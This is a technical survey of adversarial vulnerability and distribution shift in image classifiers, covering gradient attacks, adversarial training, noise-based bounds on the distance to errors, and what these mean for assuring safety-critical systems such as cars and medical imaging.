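# Adversarial vulnerability and the assurance of safety-critical AI: distribution shift and worst-case reliability

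## Basic terms of adversarial robustness, distribution shift and safety assurance

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine-learning model to give a wrong answer when someone changes its input slightly, often by less than a person would notice. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which engineers trained and tested a model and the data it receives in use. A model with an excellent benchmark score can still fail for either reason, and such failures matter most when the model steers a car, helps to fly an aircraft or reads a medical scan. The assessor, who decides whether such a system is safe enough to use, may have evidence from test scores, records of failed attacks, mathematical proofs and operating experience, each of which supports a different claim.

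### Training and scoring a classifier

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a label, such as "pedestrian". Engineers train it on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect pairs (x, y) of inputs and correct labels, choose a loss L that assigns a number to each mistake, and use an optimisation algorithm to adjust the classifier's parameters until the loss on those pairs is low.

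*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual way of dividing data into three sets. Engineers fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to check for overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but does poorly on others. They keep the test set aside until training is over, then use it to measure performance on new examples. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly.

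Applying that score to real use assumes that training, test and operational data are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Where it holds, a few thousand held-out inputs give a good estimate of the error rate in service. Castro and colleagues point out that developers often reuse the same test set over many rounds of development, so information from it leaks into training and the score drifts upwards. They add that clinical data collected after deployment lack correct labels, which makes a fall in performance hard or impossible to measure.

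### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, though the correct answer has not changed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced the best-known one. They took a photograph and calculated, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. Then they moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

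x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. The step ε was 0.007, corresponding to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with its labels, which show that GoogLeNet classified the panda as a gibbon after this step.

A linear model illustrates how such a small step can be enough. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the total by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose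 from 1.6% on the ordinary images to 99% after a step of 0.25, on a scale where blank paper is 0 and full ink is 1. They considered linearity the main cause of the problem in deep networks too, although the calculation is only approximate there.

The perturbation set is the set of input changes that an attack searches or a proof covers. Researchers usually define it by a distance. The l∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any pixel value, so an l∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74. Changing one value from black to full brightness gives an l2 distance of only 1, but its l∞ distance is also 1, more than 30 times the limit.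 A model can therefore be robust under one distance limit but not the other.

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can change, knows and wants. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on one even where nobody expects an attack, because without it no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defences, apart from small secrets that are easy to replace, such as a cryptographic key. They acknowledge that small l2 or l∞ changes match real threats poorly. Someone disguising malicious software, for instance, can alter as much of the file as they like, provided the software still works. They justify testing with small changes on the grounds that a model that fails these tests will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, though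 passing them does not guarantee robustness under those models.

The vulnerability has persisted since 2014. When presenting its guidance on adversarial machine learning, NIST, the United States standards institute, says that AI technologies "remain vulnerable to attacks".

### Kinds of distribution shift

P is the distribution of the training and test data, and Q is the distribution of the data in use. Each is a joint distribution over inputs x and labels y. It can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x), where p(x) is the distribution of inputs and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, or as p(y)·p(x|y), where p(y) is the frequency of each label and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs with that label. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between P and Q.

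In a covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. In hospitals, a frequent cause is a difference between scanners, as when developers train a model on images from a 3-tesla research MRI scanner and the clinic has a 1.5-tesla one.

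In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which the disease causes the same symptoms as before but a patient with those symptoms is now more likely to have it. If 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom, a patient with the symptom has about a 7% chance of being ill when 1% of patients are ill, and a 67% chance when 20% are. A model that learned the relation between symptom and illness at the 1% rate will miss many cases at the 20% rate.

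A concept shift changes the relation between input and label, so the same x now calls for a different y. The same survey notes that after 2020, radiologists might label certain patchy opacities in a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia where they would once have labeled them bacterial pneumonia. Administrative decisions can also cause concept shift. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that learns to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a warning sign. If the hospital adopts a policy of ordering the test more often, an order no longer indicates the same risk of sepsis.

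The kind of shift determines what engineers can do about it. According to Castro and colleagues, they can correct for a known change in the frequency of a disease by reweighting the training data. A covariate shift can be harmless if the training data covered the new inputs, but performance is not guaranteed on kinds of variation missing from that data. For a change in labelling, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or annotating data again. Terms also vary between authors. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a new class appearing, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) uses "distributional shift" only where the labelling rule is unchanged. A claim that a system "handles distribution shift" is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies the kind of shift.

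The damage from distribution shift varies a good deal. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-lesion contest fell from 82.0% balanced accuracy on familiar data to 58.8% on data chosen to reflect clinical variety. Balanced accuracy averages over the diagnoses so that common ones do not dominate. But *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven Toronto hospitals, found that models for predicting deaths carried over from academic to community hospitals, though not the other way round, and that an upgraded blood test at two sites caused no detectable shift. *WILDS* (2020), a well-known benchmark of real-world shifts, was deliberately built from datasets with large drops in performance and left out others where the drop was small. Its results therefore show how bad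 shifts can be but are a poor guide to how bad they typically are.

### Three risks for one model

Three quantities recur in the research. With d for the chosen distance and E for an expected value, they are:

- average-case risk under P: R(P) = E_P [ L(f(x), y) ]
- risk under a shifted distribution Q: R(Q) = E_Q [ L(f(x), y) ]
- worst-case risk within distance ε: R_ε(P) = E_P [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

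Average-case risk is the expected loss on inputs from one fixed distribution. In general, worst-case risk is the expected or maximum loss when an opponent chooses each input, or the whole distribution, from a stated set to make the loss as large as possible.

A toy example shows how much the three can differ. A braking model takes one input, x, the strength of a radar return from 0 to 10. An obstacle is present exactly when x is above 5, but the model brakes only when x is 6 or more. Its error set, the inputs on which it is wrong, is therefore every x above 5 and below 6. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. P gives ten inputs equal weight. Q represents a move from motorways to residential streets, where weak returns from small obstacles are common. The distance ε is 0.5.

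| Inputs x | Correct answer | Model's answer | Loss at x | Worst loss within 0.5 | Weight of each under P | Weight of each under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | clear | clear | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5.7 | obstacle | clear | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 6.1, 6.2, 6.3, 6.4 | obstacle | obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 8.0 | obstacle | obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The model is wrong on one input in ten, so R(P) is 0.10. That input has a weight of 0.64 under Q, so R(Q) is 0.64. Five of the ten inputs lie within 0.5 of an error, so R_ε(P) is 0.50. None of these small moves crosses 5, so the correct answers do not change.

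R_ε(P) can never be smaller than R(P), because the adversary may leave the input unchanged. R(Q) has no such lower bound. It is 0 if Q puts no weight on 5.7 and 1 if Q puts all its weight there. A low worst-case risk around the inputs in P therefore does not limit the risk under a Q that includes inputs further away. The two ideas overlap, because lowering the inputs 6.1 to 6.4 by half a point creates a new distribution on which the model's ordinary risk is 0.50. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) classifies adversarial robustness under covariate shift, which is reasonable as long as one remembers that an adversary chooses the shift.

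Researchers usually cannot calculate R_ε(P) exactly for a real image model because the perturbation set is too large to search, so they bound it from above and below. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the attacks tried. It is an upper bound on the true share, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof, or a statistical bound with stated confidence, that a model's output stays acceptable on a given set of inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs classified correctly with a certificate that covers the stated perturbation set. It is a lower bound on the true share. In the toy example, the true share is 50%. A weak attack that moves inputs by exactly 0.25 leaves seven of the ten correct, so robust accuracy is 70%. A crude proof method that works only for inputs more than 2.5 away from the model's threshold certifies three,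 so certified accuracy is 30%.

Adversarial training, the most common defence, means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images instead left the error rate at 86% or more.

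### Safety assurance and written requirements

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe calls a system safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. Assurance is confidence, justified by reviewable evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. Developers often present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

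For vehicles, the stated environment is called the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. Distribution shift can still occur inside this domain. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that people describe the domain in words, but the model receives pixels, which an ageing sensor alters even when the road and weather are the same. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish inputs outside the domain from rare inputs inside it. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be too scarce in the training data for the model to learn. Developers may therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches a model in use and triggers a fallback when it detects trouble.

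Conventional software assurance starts from written requirements. In civil aviation, as Goodloe describes, engineers combine the requirements with a hazard analysis and refine them into a specification, which states that if condition ψ holds before the program runs, condition φ must hold when it ends. They turn the specification into a design and then into code, showing at each step which requirement the new detail serves. Tests check the requirements one by one, and coverage measures show how thoroughly the tests exercise the branches and decisions in the code. Aviation guidelines set the strictest coverage criteria for the most critical software.

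For many learned functions, this chain fails at the first step, the specification. Nobody knows how to write down what makes a set of pixels a hummingbird, so the examples have to serve as the specification. Coverage also becomes uninformative, since a test set can easily activate every unit of a neural network without revealing much about its behaviour. Goodloe considers perception the hard case but still thinks machine learning can be assured for some functions. Engineers know how to specify collision avoidance for aircraft, for example, so a learned version can be checked in the same way as a conventional one.

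Local robustness is one of the few properties of a perception model that engineers can state precisely, and Goodloe thinks this is one reason it has attracted so much research. A network N is locally robust at an input x₀ if N(x) = N(x₀) for every x within distance δ of x₀. This definition is narrower than the word "robust" suggests, because it compares the model's answers with each other and not with the truth. In the toy example, the model gives the same wrong answer everywhere within 0.2 of the input 5.7, and so meets the definition there. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, start from a broader definition in international standards, the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No test could establish that, so for practical work they ask for a maximum tolerable deviation under a stated intensity of disturbance.

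### Why an assessor has to care about adversarial examples

One reason to assess adversarial robustness is that someone may attack the system. Anyone who gains from a model's mistake has a motive to cause one, as spammers and malware writers do. The motive is less clear for self-driving cars, and Carlini and colleagues remark that attackers may have little financial reason to make one misread a sign. An assessor should weigh this reason by who could reach the system's inputs and what they would gain.

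The other reason is that a deliberate search can reveal errors that ordinary testing misses, which matters even if no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so they would almost never distinguish this system from one that never fails. An adversary looks for the failure directly. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary cannot find a failure, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not cause one either.

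That argument holds only if the search is strong enough and the perturbation set includes the conditions the system will meet. It also does not establish how often an error found this way would occur on its own. Goodfellow and colleagues described their adversarial inputs as unlikely to occur naturally, and valued them for exposing flaws in what the model had learned. Experiments are needed to determine whether those flaws also cause failures in fog, at night or in another hospital.

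## Why errors in random noise imply errors close to ordinary inputs

Adding random noise to an image is one of the simplest distribution shifts, and a model that makes mistakes in noise usually also has adversarial examples close to its ordinary inputs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that for a model with a flat decision boundary, the error rate in noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. The same relation held approximately for the image networks they tested. This is useful to an assessor, who can measure the error rate in noise by sampling, whereas finding the error nearest to an input is a hard search problem.

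### From a noise error rate to a distance

Let x₀ be an image that the model classifies correctly. Gaussian noise of scale σ changes each pixel value by a separate random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Ford and colleagues assume that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and let d be the l2 distance from x₀ to the nearest error.

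Now suppose the boundary is flat, as it is for a linear model, so that the error set is everything on its far side. The nearest error lies directly across the boundary, at right angles to it. A noisy copy ends up in the error set only if the noise moves it further than d in that one direction, since movement in any other direction runs parallel to the boundary. The noise along any single direction is itself normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. Hence:

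μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When μ is below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so d is positive.

Ford and colleagues consider a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away from x₀. This distance does not depend on the number of pixel values n, but the distance from x₀ to a typical noisy copy does, and is about σ√n. In three dimensions that is 0.17, so the nearest error is further away than a typical noisy copy. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

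Lowering the error rate moves the nearest error away only slowly, because the tails of the normal distribution are so thin. These are the distances for the same noise and the same 3,072 dimensions:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise distance divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
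| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

People usually quote a rate of about one in a billion for catastrophic failures in aviation, though that is per flight hour, not per image. Going from 1% to that rate makes errors ten million times rarer but increases the distance to the nearest one only from 0.23 to 0.60. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.60 evenly over the image, each pixel value moves by less than 3 steps out of 255. A linear model could therefore make only one error in a billion under random noise and still fail on a change that few people would notice.

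### What the isoperimetric inequality does and does not show

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical result in probability, covers error sets of any shape. If noisy copies of x₀ fall in the error set with probability μ, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). The flat boundary attains this limit, so it is the best case. Any other arrangement of the same amount of error leaves the median noisy copy at least as close to a mistake. The inequality also gives the share of noisy copies within any distance ε of an error:

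P[ distance from a noisy copy to the error set ≤ ε ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

For any model with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error and at least 99% are within 0.47.

However, the inequality bounds distances from the noisy copies and not from the clean image. An invented example shows how different these can be. Imagine a model in 3,072 dimensions that is right everywhere within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies land beyond 5.71. The median noisy copy is then only about 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, but x₀ itself is 5.71 from one. So the step from errors in noise to errors near the clean image depends on the shape of the boundary, and only experiments can show what shape real networks have. (Certificates from randomized smoothing use the same function Φ⁻¹, but they apply to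 a model that takes a vote over many noisy copies.)

### How real networks compare with the prediction

Ford and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and two on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the error rate was 1%. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the nearest error. PGD is an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss while staying within a set distance of the starting image. It can miss the nearest error, so the distances it finds are upper bounds. Most of the results lay close to the line for a flat boundary.

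They also plotted two-dimensional slices through image space, each containing a clean image, an error from random noise and an error from PGD. In both slices the boundary looked roughly straight, and the two errors lay in the same connected region. For the CIFAR-10 image, the flat-boundary model predicted an error at distance 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. (The error rate printed with this slice is 0.21%, which would give a prediction of 0.115. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since 2.1% would give 0.081.) For the ImageNet image, a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The model predicted an error at 0.246, and PGD found a poodle error at 0.189.

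These are good matches, given that the typical noisy copies were 2.22 and 31.4 away. But when the attack on the panda could target any wrong label, it found an error at a distance of 0.024, labelled "indri", about ten times closer than predicted from the poodle errors. So the rate of one kind of error in noise is a poor guide to the distance of another kind.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line, with its nearest known errors further away than its noise error rate predicted. Part of that gap could come from PGD missing closer errors, but a greater distance makes sense, since adversarial training pushes the boundary away in exactly the directions an attack would use. Training on noisy images had a larger effect on the tolerable noise scale and a smaller one on the distance. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits did not fit the pattern at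 all. It resisted small l∞ changes, yet its accuracy in noise of scale 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to round each pixel value to one extreme or the other, which works for nearly black-and-white images. Such a network is far from linear, so the formula does not apply.

The isoperimetric inequality does apply to distances from noisy copies, and for these distances all five networks came close to the theoretical limit. Their boundaries were already about as favourable as their error rates allowed, so they could gain much more distance only by making fewer mistakes in noise. Reducing those mistakes has proved difficult. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of scale 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on those images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

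Other work on the geometry of networks helps explain why the flat-boundary model works so well. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that networks are approximately linear close to their data, which is why gradient-following attacks succeed so easily. The boundary is far away in most random directions. The loss is strongly curved in a few directions, and these tend to be the ones in which an attack succeeds.

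### Theorems on whether nearby errors are inevitable

Several researchers have tried to prove that every model for a given task must have adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, constructed a task simple enough for a proof. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere it is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran an attack that could only move a point along its own sphere, so the correct answer could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

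They prove that if a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, where p is at least one half but less than 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. The proof resembles the one for the Gaussian case. Among error sets of a given size, a cap around one pole has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere. But almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, so even a tiny cap must extend nearly to the equator, close to most other points. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of one in ten million limits the average distance to roughly 0.23.

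The theorem does not apply to a model with no errors, and such a model exists for this task. Gilmer and colleagues found one by training a simpler network, whose form suited the spheres, on an unlimited supply of new points. When they limited it to a million training points, it still had adversarial examples, although its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. They also started the network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. This lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

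Much of this may not carry over to real images. Gilmer and colleagues themselves described a hypothetical error set for handwritten digits that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. So geometry alone would allow this network to be about five times as robust without being more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

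Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a more general result for images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They make two main assumptions. The classifier gives every possible image a label, with the class in question taking up at most half of the space, and the probability density of that class never exceeds some number U. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

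1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

A later paper corrects a misprint in the exponent of the published statement. If a class spreads evenly over half the space, U is 2, and at least 98.6% of its images are within a distance of 1 of a different label. For comparison, opposite corners of the space are 55 apart in 3,072 dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues define adversarial examples more broadly than usual, including changes that alter the correct answer. For a perfect classifier, the theorem therefore shows only that the true classes lie close together. The assumption about U is also very demanding. Neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other, so a real class occupies a tiny part of the space and U is enormous. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and list ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion, including highly concentrated classes and classifiers that can answer "don't know".

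They also showed that adding pixels does not by itself make a classifier more vulnerable. If each pixel of a digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the l2 distance needed to attack the best possible classifier grows by a factor of b, and so does the l2 norm of the image. They suspect that the complexity of the images matters more. Digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were far harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 values.

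In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested both points on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They estimated the volume each class occupies and found that it shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. The estimates are rough because they had to create extra images with flips, crops and filters to get enough data. Still, when they put these volumes into the theorem, the guaranteed probability was below zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for such images.

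Higher resolution nevertheless made attacks easier by their measure, the mean squared change per pixel value needed for 90% success. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, it fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures, based on the most robust of 16 models at each resolution. But the total l2 distance rose by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Enlarging the small images by copying each pixel into a block would have raised the distance by a factor of 6.25, so the larger images were more vulnerable than their size alone would explain. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the images or in the networks.

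### The rival account: predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes adversarial examples to what models learn from their data. It defines a feature as any function g that turns an input x into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive when an adversary changes each input as harmfully as the perturbation set allows. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

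In their main experiment, they took CIFAR-10 images, chose a target class for each, and changed each image very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled each image with its target class, so to a person the training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. With random target classes, it scored a surprising 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The new network must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for real images.

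Ilyas and colleagues' second version of the experiment largely answers the objection that the changes might also have carried some robust information about the target class. They chose the target by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned to associate visible features with these labels would do badly on real images, but the new network still scored 43.7%.

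In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on these images, without adversarial examples, was considerably more robust than one trained the same way on the originals. The number of pixels had not changed, which counts against explaining adversarial vulnerability by dimension alone.

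Researchers still disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things, which people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are fully useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

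The two accounts are largely compatible. The noise formula relates the error rate in random noise to the distance to the decision boundary, but it does not explain why the boundary is where it is. Fragile features are one possible explanation. Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the fragile-features account with two normally distributed classes. The best classifier for these classes is linear, so the noise formula holds exactly.

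An invented example of this kind has two features. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.025. A classifier that uses only the first feature is wrong 2.3% of the time, and an average input is 1 away from its boundary. The most accurate classifier relies almost entirely on the second feature. It is wrong about 4 times in a million, but an average input is 0.125 from its boundary. Noise of scale 0.05 makes this classifier fail on 0.6% of noisy copies of that input, exactly the rate given by the formula, and would almost never make the first classifier fail. Relying on the fragile second feature causes the higher accuracy, the errors in noise and the nearby adversarial example.

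The accounts conflict if someone takes either as the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues reject the view that adversarial examples are mere accidents of high-dimensional geometry, but they allow for causes besides non-robust features. They cite adversarial examples constructed by the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network learns nothing useful about real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of trained weights. Removing every non-robust feature from the training data would not eliminate these errors.

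## Whether adversarial training helps under natural distribution shift

Training a model to resist small deliberate changes to its inputs helps with only some accidental changes. It might be expected to help with fog, a new camera or another hospital's scanner, because models that make mistakes on inputs with random noise usually also make mistakes on inputs close to ordinary ones. Adversarially trained models do cope better with noise and some kinds of blur, but they do worse than ordinary models in fog and at low contrast, and they are seldom more accurate on photographs from new sources.

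### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data low. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss low:

min over θ of E_P [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The expression in the outer brackets, averaged over P, is the worst-case risk R_ε(P). The maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the most harmful change δ to each input while the model stays fixed. The minimum is the engineer's problem, which is to find the parameters that leave the attacker with the least to gain. Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the standard procedure in 2017. For an l∞ limit, it repeats three steps for each small batch of training images:

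1. Add a small random change δ to each image.
2. Inner step: run K rounds of the PGD attack, each of which moves every pixel value by a small amount α and cuts back any change larger than ε: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε).
3. Outer step: adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where η is the step size.

Each round of the inner step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with five rounds takes roughly six times as much computation as ordinary training. Because PGD can miss the most harmful change, the training loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a low value does not prove that the model is robust.

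Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, use two variants that give up less ordinary accuracy. One averages the loss on the clean image and the loss on the attacked image. The other, called TRADES, minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x + δ))

The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term penalises any change in the model's answer under attack, whether or not the answer was correct. A larger β gives more weight to stability.

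These formulas average over P and take the maximum only over changes up to ε, so none of them refers to the shifted distribution Q. Distributionally robust optimization, by contrast, takes the maximum over whole distributions. Thick fog alters most pixel values by far more than 8/255, so any benefit from adversarial training in fog must be a side effect of what the model learned from much smaller changes.

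### Simulated noise, blur and weather

CIFAR-10-C is a benchmark that applies 15 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used it to compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, one trained on images with Gaussian noise, and one trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations. These are their accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five levels:

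| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 84.9 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
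| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, and lowered it on seven. The losses in accuracy were largest at high severity. Ford and colleagues report that at the most severe level, adversarial training cut accuracy from 76.6% to 44.2% in fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% at low contrast.

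Whether this is an overall improvement depends on how the results are averaged. Mean accuracy rose by almost four points, but the benchmark's other summary, mean corruption error, worsened from 100 to 108. This measure divides the model's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate and then averages the ratios. In fog the error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7, and a few ratios of that size outweigh gains such as the 0.68 for impulse noise. An assessor of a car that will drive in fog needs the error rate for fog, since neither average is much use for that purpose.

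The estimated harm from adversarial training also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The adversarially trained network scored 77% on contrast in both papers, but the ordinary network scored 82% in Yin and colleagues' tests and 92% in Ford and colleagues', so the estimated harm is 5 points in the first paper and 15 in the second.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which describe broad areas of light and dark, to high frequencies, which describe fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Random noise has its energy spread evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of it is fine detail. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect fine detail, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly affect the broad areas. If adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail,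 the network should perform better on noisy images and worse on foggy ones.

Yin and colleagues tested this by adding single wave patterns of fixed size to the images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, while the adversarially trained network was far more robust at high frequencies but slightly less so at the lowest. When they added noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. They also trained a network without any attacks, behind a filter that removes fine detail. Like the adversarially trained network, it gained on glass blur (to 87.7%) and lost on fog (to 81.9%) and contrast (to 69.2%).

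They also trained a network on noise with the same frequency content as fog. This should have helped in fog, but accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily but needs the low frequencies, which carry most of the information in natural images. Frequency is therefore a good guide to which corruptions adversarial training helps with, but not to how to fix the others.

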